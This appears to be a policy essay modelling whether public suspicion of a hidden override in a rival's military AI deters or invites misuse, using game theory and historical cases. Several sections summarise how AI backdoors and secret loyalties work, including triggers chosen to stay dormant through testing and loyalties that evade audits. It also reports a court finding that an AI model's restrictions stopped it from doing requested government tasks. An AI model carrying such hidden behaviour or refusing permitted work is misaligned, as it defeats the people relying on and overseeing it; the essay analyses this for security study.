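# Does Public Suspicion of a Hidden Override in a Rival's AI Deter Misuse or Invite It?

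## What a hidden override is, and whom suspicion might deter or tempt

A hidden override is a concealed feature that lets someone take control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, disable it or change its behaviour without its user's consent. This matters to armed forces because they now use AI to sift intelligence, write software and support operations, and they do not always trust the company or country that built it. If a government publicly claims that a rival's AI has a hidden override, the rival may rely on that AI less, and other people may start to look for the override.

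Suppose states A and B are close to war. A's defence minister says on television that the AI which assigns targets to B's drones contains a hidden override that somebody outside B's chain of command can use. The minister doesn't say who and offers no proof. B's commanders had planned to open the war with those drones. They have never heard of an override, and when they ask their engineers, the engineers cannot rule one out.

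A loosely similar case arose in April 2026, involving network equipment rather than AI. Iran's Fars News Agency reported that a "significant" amount of US-made communications equipment had suddenly stopped working during a US attack in Isfahan province, according to Arab Times' *Iran Says U.S.-Made Network Devices Failed Simultaneously During Attack* (2026). Iranian media named Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and MikroTik. They said devices rebooted or dropped offline even though Iran had already cut itself off from the global internet, and speculated that a satellite signal or a pre-set time could activate hidden firmware, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes*. This is one side's allegation in a war. The Iranian reports also raised botnets (networks of hijacked devices) as a possibility, as SC Media noted in *Iran alleges US cyberattacks;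 China amplifies claims*, and a botnet doesn't require a feature hidden by the manufacturer.

### Three forms of override

A remote kill switch only disables a system. A supplier that runs an army's targeting model on its own servers already has something like one, because it can cut off access. A hidden one would be a shutdown command sent over a maintenance channel the army does not know about.

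A backdoor is a concealed way into a system, or a concealed behaviour set off by a trigger, which can be a particular input, a date or a condition. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, gives the example of a drone trained to work normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then malfunction or fail to engage. Enemy soldiers can set this off by painting the marker on their vehicles, without sending the drone a command. A careful attacker can also require two triggers at once and choose one that never occurs in the developer's laboratory, so that the behaviour stays dormant through testing.

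A secret loyalty is an AI model's concealed disposition to advance one actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls that actor the principal, which could be an adversary state, an AI company executive or another powerful actor. An intelligence model with such a loyalty might underestimate one country's forces slightly in most reports and badly in the few that affect a decision. Whoever planted the loyalty set a goal, and the model works out case by case what serves it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which tested whether auditors could find loyalties planted in models, places secret loyalties and backdoors on one spectrum according to how general the concealed behaviour is.

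Some forms of override are easier for an outsider to exploit than others. Anyone who finds the channel and the command can use a kill switch, and anyone who learns the trigger can set off a backdoor. A secret loyalty is harder to take over because it serves one principal. An outsider who discovers it gains mostly knowledge, unless they can pass for the principal or the loyalty is activated by a password.

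The definition excludes plain sabotage, which Banerjee and Aarne describe as making a model less capable or slower, because nobody can switch it on at will. It also excludes restrictions that the developer announces openly, although a nervous user may treat them much like a hidden override.

### Who holds the key

The key holder is whoever can activate the override, and the minister's accusation means something different depending on who that is.

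Suppose the override belongs to B's own leader, or to the company that built the system for B. Then B's generals learn little from the accusation about whether the drones will work against A. The accusation might even reassure A. Lonergan (2025) warns in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that delegating decisions to AI in ways that nobody can easily reverse undermines reassurance between adversaries, and a leader with an override can reverse them. The accusation damages trust inside B, where officers may wonder whether the leader means to use the drones against them, and the leader may wonder the same about the developer. Banerjee and Aarne take the risk from developers seriously because senior executives often have authority over security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need.

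The accusation is most damaging when the key holder is a foreign state, or a supplier that might side with one, because B's system would then fail in the very war B bought it for. If A itself holds the key, the minister has threatened B but also put the override at risk, because B will now look for it.

A dispute inside the United States suggests how little a military may need before it drops a supplier. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic told the court that it had no kill switch and no way to see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). A federal appeals court still upheld the exclusion in September. The statute covers the risk that any person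 "may" sabotage a product or maliciously introduce an unwanted function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the department had ample support because Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks government users requested, and a dispute over an ongoing operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The opinion emphasized the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

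So doubt was enough, without proof of any switch. The case is still a weak match for the minister's accusation, because Anthropic is a domestic supplier and had openly declared its restrictions. In August, a judge in San Francisco had also struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. The litigation may not be over, since Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it likely that the full appeals court would rehear the case. While the Pentagon argued that the firm was a risk, the administration was moving to deploy the firm's Mythos model across the federal government.

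Sometimes nobody knows who holds the key. In April 2026, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, described a covert industry that plants false data and backdoors in large AI models in China. It attributed the work only to "malicious actors". When an accusation is this vague about the culprit, B has nobody to threaten, bargain with or pay off, and it cannot tell in which war its system would fail. The situation is more attractive to outsiders, because they may be able to get a key with no known owner first.

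### What counts as misuse

Misuse can mean several different acts, and suspicion may deter some while inviting others. One is aggressive use of the AI by the state that owns it, such as B launching its drones or threatening to.

Another is theft or copying, which American officials mostly had in mind in 2026. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. In this technique, called distillation, the copier queries a model millions of times and uses the answers to build a dataset that replicates the model's behavior, as Axios explained in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the FBI and two other US agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in a joint advisory, and China's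 Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

Then there is the intruder, who neither built the override nor owns the system, and who finds the way in and uses it.

If B believes the minister, aggressive use becomes less attractive to B. Thieves may hesitate too, because a backdoor sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals the weights also steals the backdoor. It is less clear whether a copy made by distillation would inherit it, since the copier sees only the model's answers, and a trigger that never came up in the queries may leave no trace in them. But suspicion tempts intruders, so one press conference could keep B's drones on the ground and also send several intelligence services looking for the backdoor.

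### The case for each answer

The argument that suspicion deters rests on how an override differs from the ordinary breakdowns that commanders plan for. If one drone in twenty crashes, they send more. An override could stop all twenty at once, at a time the enemy chooses, or turn them around, and spares wouldn't help because they run the same model. A general who thinks there is even a modest chance of this has reason to leave the system out of an opening attack. Above a certain probability, called the state's reliance threshold, B does better not using the system at all.

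B also cannot easily resolve its doubt by testing the model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that backdoors are extraordinarily hard to detect for security teams who do not know what they are looking for, and that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has none. In a hypothetical scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, set in 2028, Chinese operatives corrupt a popular American coding model. The developer finds out nine months after release, and government and industry have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they cannot tell safe code from poisoned code. The tampering in this scenario is confirmed, so it gives an upper bound on what an accusation alone could do. But the mechanism seems right to the extent that doubt about a model spreads to everything it has helped produce.

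The argument that suspicion invites misuse starts from the same difficulty. If a backdoor is so hard to find without knowing what to look for, then the news that one exists, and in which system, is valuable, and the minister has just made it public. A search that would have wasted the time of an intelligence agency's best people becomes a reasonable bet, because success could give the agency control of a whole fleet. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even states have finite resources for such attacks and hold back for fear of getting caught. A public accusation weakens both restraints, because intruders learn where to look and can expect the blame to fall on the unnamed party that everyone already believes has the key.

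A's government could also become more willing to start the war if it convinces itself that B's weapons will not fire.

Both arguments can be right, about different people. Much depends on whether B can repair or replace its AI before an outsider finds the way in, and on whether B has an alternative. Fedasiuk reports that Chinese models went from one percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, even though fears about their security were public. This suggests that suspicion alone will not drive users away from a system they find useful. It is weak evidence about how generals would act, however, because those users mostly wanted something cheap and good, and a start-up loses far less from a hidden flaw than an army does.

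### Deterrence and signals

In the classic formulation that Lonergan takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, deterrence combines credible threats with assurances to prevent an adversary from taking an undesirable action. The threat may be punishment, or it may be denial, meaning that the attack would not work. With a suspected override, the threat is denial, and B holds back because its drones may fail.

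A hidden override gives an adversary little assurance. The adversary has to believe that it will escape punishment if it complies, but B has no idea whether the key holder will leave its drones alone if it behaves well. B can remove the danger only by finding the override or replacing the AI, and once it has done so the suspicion no longer restrains it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three requirements for open threats of sabotage: clear red lines that others can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the threat, and the will to follow through. A's minister set no red line and did not claim that A could carry out sabotage.

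Signalling is the attempt to change what another party believes about one's abilities or intentions, but liars can do it too. Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make as easily when it is false as when it is true. The minister's statement is close to cheap talk because A would like B to distrust its drones whether or not there is an override, so B has good reason to discount it.

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who was bluffing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, distinguish four kinds of cost:

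- A state bears sunk costs at once, whatever it does later.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, again whatever it does.
- A state that ties its hands pays only if it breaks its word.
- Reducible costs come up front, and the state recovers some of them by acting as it said it would.

Their subject is promises, but accusations can be sorted in much the same way. If A had been using the same model and now removes it from its own forces, it bears a cost that a bluffer would rather avoid. If A publishes the trigger, B can check the claim for itself and then remove the backdoor. Staking A's reputation on the claim ought to discourage bluffing, since governments suffer when others catch them in a falsehood. Here that risk is small, because hardly anyone can prove that a model contains no override. US officials have long feared hidden backdoors in Chinese models. Although Semafor's *Censorship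 in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* noted that no solid evidence had ever confirmed this fear, nobody has had to retract it.

### What publicity adds

A could have quietly counted on B's drones failing, or told B privately about its suspicion, without anyone else learning of it. A minister who voices the suspicion on television cannot limit who hears it, so it reaches B, every third party and the key holder at the same time.

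B gets a warning. It can search the system, patch it, put people back into the decisions or buy something else. It also has to assume that its neighbours watched the broadcast and will take its threats less seriously, even if the drones are sound.

Third parties treat public suspicion of an override as news about the product as much as about B. Iran's allegation concerned equipment used in many countries, and SC Media reported that Chinese state media amplified it. B's allies and other buyers of the same AI now have to ask whether their copies have the flaw, and so does anyone who wants to exploit it.

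The key holder may have the most at stake of anyone who heard the broadcast. Before the broadcast, it could wait for the best moment to act. Now B's engineers are searching for the override, and the key may stop working any week. The key holder can hide the override deeper, do nothing and hope the engineers don't find it, or use it while it still works. In the last case, the minister's warning will have helped cause the attack it described.

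## How suspicion changes each side's choices: a model with numbers

A small model helps show when suspicion would keep B's drones on the ground and when it would lead an intruder to look for the override. Its numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real weapon, and different values would change every threshold below.

### When B stops relying on its drones

Let p be the chance, as B sees it, that the override exists. Let q be the chance that somebody would use it during the operation if it does exist. The chance that the override fires is then r = pq. B gains V if the drones work, loses L if the override fires, and gets 0 if it leaves them out and fights some other way. On average, relying on them is worth

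(1 − r)V − rL = V − r(V + L).

This is positive as long as r is below V/(V + L), which is B's reliance threshold.

Suppose V is 10 and L is 30, since drones that turn around mid-attack do more harm than working drones do good. The threshold is then 10/40, or 0.25. If B thinks a key holder would usually use the override in a war, and puts q at 0.8, r reaches 0.25 when p reaches 0.3125. Say B put p at 0.1 before the minister's broadcast, so that relying on the drones had a value of 6.8. If B now puts p at 0.4, it still thinks there is probably no override, but the value falls to −2.8 and B grounds the drones.

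The result depends heavily on how large the loss from a betrayal is compared with the gain from a success. A user who stood to lose only 10, as a start-up might, would tolerate an r of up to 0.5. The result also depends on B's alternatives. If B had a decent substitute worth 4, it would ground the drones once p reached about 0.19. If fighting without them meant a defeat worth −10, B would keep flying them until p reached 0.625.

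### What a clean search restores

B will probably have its engineers look for the override before it gives up the drones. Suppose their search finds 70% of the overrides that exist and never flags a sound system. Out of 100 systems with p = 0.4, 40 contain an override, and the search misses 12 of them. The other 60 are sound, so 72 systems come back clean. Since 12 of those 72 have an override, by Bayes' rule p falls to about 0.17 after a clean result. Relying on the drones is then worth 4.7 again, so B flies them.

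B would stay on the ground after a clean search only if the search missed at least about 68% of overrides. That is plausible for a narrow secret loyalty if the auditors can only question the model from outside. The more B suspected to begin with, the better the search has to be. From a starting p of 0.6, a clean result from the same 70% search leaves p at 0.31, barely under the threshold. Searching twice helps only if the second team doesn't share the first team's blind spots. Two clean results from truly independent searches would lower p from 0.4 to about 0.06, but B might learn nothing from running the same tests again.

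The model can also be used to calculate the value of a search to B. Relying on a system that certainly has an override is worth −22 (10 minus 0.8 × 40). If B searches at p = 0.4 and flies only after a clean result, it has a 60% chance of 10 and a 12% chance of −22, for an expected value of about 3.4. Without the search it would get 0. At p = 0.1, the same search would have added only about 1.5. The rise in suspicion therefore more than doubles the search's value to B, even if there is no override to find.

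That gives A a motive to accuse B whether or not the charge is true. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that states reveal weapons partly to provoke competitors into spending on defences against a capability they don't fully understand. He is writing about states that disclose their own capabilities, but a false accusation could waste B's money in much the same way.

In this model a free search can only help B, because the override is either there or not before anybody looks. This no longer holds if other people choose their actions based on what B can detect. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that better information can hurt a defender that cannot commit in advance to how it will respond. Their game is about deterring attacks, so it applies to B's search only if someone is still deciding whether to plant or use an override.

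### When an intruder starts looking

Now add an intruder who wants to take over the override. Suppose a search costs the intruder 2 and has a 0.2 chance of finding an override that exists, and a successful search brings a prize worth 50. If the intruder shares B's estimate of p, searching is worth 0.2 × 50 × p − 2, or 10p − 2, which is positive once p passes 0.2. At p = 0.1 the intruder would lose 1 on average, and at p = 0.4 it would gain 2. The same rise in suspicion that grounds B's drones also makes the search worthwhile.

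B is worst off between 0.2 and 0.3125, where the intruder is already searching and the drones are still flying.

This assumes that the override keeps its value to the intruder after B grounds the drones. It might, if B still uses the AI for logistics or if other armies run the same model. But if the override is worth having only while the drones fly, the intruder will lose interest once B grounds them. Then only the range between 0.2 and 0.3125 is dangerous, and a very alarming accusation is safer for B than a mildly alarming one.

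The details the minister reveals can matter more than how many people believe the charge. If the minister names the maintenance channel that carries the shutdown command, the intruder's chance of finding the override might rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Searching would then be worthwhile whenever p is at least 0.08, so even an intruder who doubted the charge would search.

Intruders in turn raise q, which changes B's decision. Suppose B's own leader holds the override and has only a 0.1 chance of using it in the operation. B would fly the drones even if it were certain that the override existed, because r could not exceed 0.1. Now suppose five intruders also search for the override independently, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and any who succeeds would use it against B. The chance that somebody uses the override rises to about 0.7, and B would fly the drones only if p were below about 0.35. B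 may therefore accept the risk of an override while it is secret, but not once outsiders hear of it.

The intruder may also fear punishment, and an accusation can weaken that fear by giving B somebody else to blame. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender sees an uncertain signal of who attacked it and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then attack more too, because they can "hide behind" the chief suspect. Their example is the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency attacked the opening ceremony using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already an obvious suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures.

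Suppose an intruder who used the override would face a punishment of 100 if identified, and B would correctly identify the intruder 40% of the time. The expected punishment of 40 cuts the prize from 50 to 10, so searching would only break even if the override were certain to exist. Now suppose the minister's broadcast persuades B that a foreign power is behind anything that goes wrong, and B's chance of identifying the real intruder drops to 10%. The prize rises to 40, and searching is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.25. In the original model, however, the chief suspect draws suspicion by actually attacking more often. A minister's words would have the same effect only to the extent that B believed them.

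### When a rival counts on the override

A could go further and start the war because it expects B's drones to fail. Suppose A gains 20 if the override fires and loses 60 if it doesn't. A then expects to gain from attacking only if r is above 0.75, which requires p above about 0.94. If A shared B's estimate of 0.4, that would be far too low to justify an attack.

| Believed chance of an override (p) | Value to B of relying on the drones | Value to an intruder of searching | Value to A of attacking |
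|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.8 | −1.0 | −53.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −44.0 |
| 0.40 | −2.8 | 2.0 | −34.4 |
| 0.95 | −20.4 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, if B also put p at 0.95, it would have grounded the drones long before, and A would face whatever B used in their place. So A's plan makes sense only if A knows something B doesn't, most obviously if A holds the key itself. Then p is 1 for A, r is 0.8, and the attack is worth 4. An accusation on television makes such an attack harder because it warns B.

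It may also make the attack more urgent. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how two states can end up at war even when they know everything relevant about each other. In one version of his model they divide a stream of benefits, and a war would destroy a fraction d of it. One state is about to grow stronger. It would like to buy its rival off with promises of generous treatment later, but nobody can hold it to those promises once it is strong. If its chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ, and both states care enough about the future, the rival prefers to fight now whenever

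Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the tipping point is a rise of 0.25.

A repair to B's drones could produce a jump of that size. Suppose B would win 40% of the time with the override in place and 70% of the time without it. Then A has reason to strike before B's engineers finish. If the repair would raise B's chance only to 60%, A does better to bargain. The speed of the repair also matters, because Powell compares the shift in each period with what the two sides save by not fighting. A repair that raised B's chance by ten percentage points in each of three periods would not meet his condition, although the total is the same 30 points.

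The simpler model can include the same pressure. So far, A's payoff from staying at home has been 0. If staying at home instead means facing repaired drones next year, with a payoff of -20, A will attack once r passes 0.5, or p passes 0.625. Anyone but the key holder would still need a lot of confidence to attack. But the minister who announces the override also prompts the repair, which gives A's own generals a reason to attack sooner.

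### How far an accusation should move B

The rise in p from 0.1 to 0.4 was an assumption. Whether a minister's statement could raise p that much depends on how often such a minister would say the same thing if there were no override.

Suppose A would make the accusation 90% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The accusation is then 1.8 times as likely if the override exists. B starts at p = 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, B multiplies those odds by 1.8, which gives 1 to 5, or a p of about 0.17. B flies as before, and the intruder stays at home. But a search of B's own systems that costs 2 is now worthwhile, though it was not at p = 0.1.

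B would ground the drones only on evidence about four times likelier if the override exists than if it doesn't. The intruder starts to search once p reaches 0.2, which takes evidence only 2.25 times likelier. If the minister offers a leaked document that is three times likelier if the charge is true, p rises to 0.25, so the intruder starts to search while B keeps flying. A half-convincing accusation therefore has the worst effect here. The order of the two thresholds depends on the numbers chosen, however. If searching lowered the intruder's payoff by 4 instead of 2, its threshold would be 0.4, and B would ground the drones at a lower p than the intruder would need to search.

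The accusation's effect also depends on what B believed before. If B had bought its AI from a supplier it already half distrusted, and started at 0.25, the minister's accusation alone would raise p to 0.375, and B would ground the fleet. Repeating the accusation raises p further only if the accusers are independent. Three ministers from three countries, each as unreliable as A's and each with their own sources, would raise p from 0.1 to about 0.39. If two of them are only repeating the third, B should count one accusation.

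An accusation from A should sometimes reassure B. Suppose B is sure that only A could hold the key. A would then normally keep quiet about a real override to protect it. If A would make the accusation 10% of the time when it had an override and 50% of the time when it had none, hearing it should lower B's p from 0.1 to about 0.02.

A could overcome this by proving that it has the key, for example by switching off one of B's drones during an exercise. B's p would go to 1 and r to 0.8, and B would ground the fleet. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, analyse disclosures of this kind. They built a formal model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender, each unsure how strong the other is, and found three situations in which revealing a secret military capability is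 rational:

- A state that is much stronger than its rival realises can reveal a capability as a substitute for direct military pressure.
- Against a roughly equal rival who is taking reckless risks, a state can reveal a capability to make the rival think again.
- A state whose forces have performed badly in some other war can reveal a capability to compensate for the impression of weakness.

Switching off a drone could fit any of these. The first is perhaps the closest, since A would be showing what it could do to B's forces without firing on them. Jensen and colleagues say the rival must notice the disclosure and read it as evidence about the military balance. A could easily fail to meet that condition, because B's engineers might log one lost drone as a crash. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a disclosure can trigger escalation or give the adversary time to develop countermeasures.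 The risk of countermeasures is serious with an override, because B would learn from the demonstration that there is something to repair and might learn where it is.

### Why an honest accuser struggles to be believed

If A doesn't hold the key, it has nothing to demonstrate. It might try a costly signal instead, but a liar has more to gain from being believed than an honest A does.

Suppose B's drones would inflict a loss of 8 on A in a war if they worked. If there is no override, persuading B to ground them spares A the full 8. If there is one, and it would have stopped the drones 80% of the time anyway, persuading B spares A only 1.6. So A would burn up to 8 to be believed if it were lying, but at most 1.6 if it were telling the truth. B therefore can't identify an honest accuser by its willingness to burn money, because a liar would match any sum an honest accuser was willing to burn.

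Patell and Guest reach a similar result about promises. In their game, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If the rival waits, the leading state acquires overwhelming power through AI and chooses whether to exploit it. If exploited, the rival loses V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than c. No sunk cost can separate the two types, because the aggressive state gains more from avoiding the war. Any sunk cost high enough to deter it from sending the signal would also deter the restrained state.

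In theory, a penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation, both types make the promise and keep it. The rival never learns which type it faces, but it doesn't need to. The penalty can separate the types only in the odd case where the aggressive state would rather fight at once than hold overwhelming power without using it.

The rival in Patell and Guest's model has a threshold much like B's. When they allow for the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive later, the rival holds back only while that chance is no more than c/V<sub>B</sub>. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being exploited, a chance above one in ten leads to war. As with the drones, a state can act on a danger it thinks unlikely if the loss would be large enough.

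Patell and Guest adapted their game from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which compares sunk costs, such as mobilizing troops, with tied hands, such as a public commitment that a domestic audience would punish leaders for breaking. In the equilibria of Fearon's games, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

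Tying hands looks like the better option for A too, because the penalty can depend on whether the charge is true. Suppose A would lose 40 if somebody exposed a false accusation. A liar who gains 8 from being believed would then stay silent if the chance of exposure were above 0.2. With a charge so hard to disprove, that chance is probably far lower. A can raise it by promising to publish the trigger by a certain date, because a liar would have no trigger to publish. Publishing it would convince B, but intruders would no longer have to search for it.

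A could also stop using the AI. If A runs the same model, has the same stakes as B and faces the same danger, it loses 10 by giving up a sound system but avoids an expected loss of 22 by giving up one with an override. A liar would lose 10 to gain 8, so it would not do this. An honest accuser would want to drop the system anyway. This seems the hardest of A's signals to fake, though it only works if the accuser has something to give up.

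Fearon noted that the logic that rules out bluffing in his games doesn't seem to operate in every real case. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) offers one reason. Mobilization costs money up front, but it also improves a state's chance of winning if war comes, and in his model of signals that do both, bluffing is possible again. B should be wary for the same reason if A backs its accusation by strengthening its air defences, which costs money but which A might want to do anyway.

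Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on how people judge signals with each of the four kinds of cost that Patell and Guest use. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, which the sender can partly recover by doing as it said, improved credibility even when they were low. If governments react in the same way, a diplomatic protest or a token ban would add little credibility to the minister's broadcast. A's decision to replace its own copies of the AI resembles a reducible cost, since A recovers part of the expense if the override is real. But Quek's experiments measured how credible people found a sender's commitment, and the results may not apply to an accusation about somebody else's software.

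### What the model leaves out

In this model B is a single decision-maker, which real governments are not. Suppose grounding the drones would end the career of the general who championed them, which the general counts as a loss of 5. The general will then fly them until p reaches about 0.47, and so would take them to war at 0.4, when B as a whole would be better off grounding them. An officer who expected to be blamed for a failure would be more cautious. If the blame doubled L to 60, that officer would ground the drones at a p of only 0.18. Powell describes the same kind of split in decisions about war. If fighting and winning would improve a faction's chance of staying in power, it may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country.

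The model also covers only one round. Over several years, B would track A's accusations. If B came to think that A makes an accusation 80% of the time when there is no override, the next accusation would raise p only from 0.1 to 0.11. A would then have a reason to save its accusations for real overrides. Patell and Guest explain why this restraint may fail when it is most needed. States hold one another to account because they expect to deal with one another again, and a state that expects to dominate everyone after the next war has less reason to fear ruining its reputation. They are writing about a state with overwhelming AI, but a weaker form of their point seems to apply to any government that thinks it can win the war by lying once more.

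The model fixes the value of B's alternative at 0, but in practice it would depend partly on what others do. If A keeps flying its own drones, B may feel unable to ground its fleet even when p is 0.4. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a similar dependence in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that each state would rather not race to build superintelligence and will do so only if it believes others will. B might also rush out a replacement and check it less carefully than the original. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a similar trade-off in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, where states racing to deploy a powerful military technology give up some safety for performance. They find that revealing information about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, so publicity about B's weakness may not make everyone more careful.

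The model's assumption that everybody handles probabilities well is the one most likely to be wrong. Jensen and colleagues warn that intelligence agencies tend to inflate threats and assume the worst, and that political factions seize on whichever report supports their position. Governments also blame the wrong party. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Defense Department discovered intruders in its networks and at first blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that it even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

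Victims can also miss real sabotage. For more than a year, the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. After a public accusation, B's engineers would instead be prone to mistake ordinary faults for sabotage. Drones crash for many reasons, and a commander who has just heard the minister on television may take the next ordinary crash as proof.

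## Secret military capabilities: when states reveal them and when they hide them

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has secretly built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks with nuclear weapons. The Soviet ambassador reveals this only after a rogue American general has launched an attack, and another American general calls it "an obvious commie trick". Dr. Strangelove is exasperated because the machine could not deter an attack if the Americans didn't know about it.

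Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that the film's Soviets gained no military advantage by keeping their machine secret, since it would have worked just as well if they had announced it. Real armed forces often face a harder choice. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a technique for disabling missiles may fail as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits. Green and Long call a capability clandestine if it loses much of its effect once the opponent understands it. A hidden override in B's drones fits this description.

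Real states have also kept deterrents secret. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, which Mahnken describes as its own version of the Doomsday Machine, and did not disclose it for some time. *Invisible Stop Signs* (LaMonica, 2021) recounts a case from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that nearly ended in nuclear war. The US Navy used practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Soviets had secretly given the submarine a 15-kiloton nuclear torpedo, which could hardly have deterred the Americans, because they assumed that B-59, like most submarines of its class, carried no nuclear weapons. The captain said he would prepare the torpedo for launch, and a senior officer on board talked him out of it.

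### The trade-off and the two tests

A state with a clandestine capability deters nobody if it says nothing about it. It can tell the rival what it is able to do and withhold the details, but the rival may react like the general in the film. It can also prove its claim with a demonstration, but this may teach the rival how to defend itself, which would destroy both the military advantage and the deterrent. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". His statement does not specify which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

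Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in International Security, think that states in long peacetime rivalries can have more reason to signal clandestine capabilities than most earlier scholars had held. Those scholars saw few incentives to do so. Holmes (2020), a naval strategist, explains the difference in *Article Review 145*, a review of the article. In a crisis or a war, the armed forces need to keep any advantage they have over a watchful enemy. Peacetime competition is largely about swaying allies, rivals and the public at home, so a state may accept some military loss for a political gain.

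Green and Long's two tests are how easily the state could replace the capability if it lost it, and how well the opponent could counter it. Their argument is verbal, but a rough formula can express it. Suppose a capability is worth W in a war, its best substitute is worth S, and c is the chance that an opponent who learns of the capability finds a countermeasure in time. By revealing the capability, the state loses c(W − S) on average, so it should do so only if the political gain is larger. If W is 10, S is 8 and c is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.6. If W is still 10 but there is no substitute (S is 0) and c is 0.9, the expected loss is 9.

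In 1983, after the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, the Reagan administration showed that Moscow was lying about the shooting by disclosing that the United States had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio. The disclosure seems to have risked relatively little. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their powerful air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist a major overhaul. Green and Long say only that this "may have been" why Washington was willing to reveal the intercepts.

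### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail fairly close to the American coast to bring cities within range, and on the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with a network of underwater microphones. At a certain depth, sound bends back and forth within a layer of the ocean and travels far with little loss, so the microphones could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away. They gave only a rough position, which American submarines and aircraft used to search for the boat. An American submarine might then follow a Soviet one for its entire patrol. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by Long and Green, reports that in 1970 alone American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing.

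The United States hid how well it could track Soviet submarines, for fear that the Soviets would build quieter ones. Then a spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets did build quieter submarines. Green and Long write that the United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them.

There is good evidence for the tracking, including declassified records and the recollections of Admiral David Jeremiah, a commander of the Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, who said that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number. The spies' effect on Soviet behaviour is less clear. From the 1970s the Soviets kept many of their missile submarines in protected waters near home, but they had also acquired missiles that could reach the United States from there. Holmes attributes the move partly to better Western tracking and partly to an old Soviet preference for defence.

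Moscow could also have known for years, from public statements, what the US Navy wanted to do. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to infer that the submarines were targets. The spies could tell Moscow how well the Navy was doing, which made the threat believable and showed the Soviets what they had to fix.

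### CANOPY WING

In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. This case is the closest of these to a kill switch, although the Americans seem to have found a flaw in the Soviet system rather than planted one.

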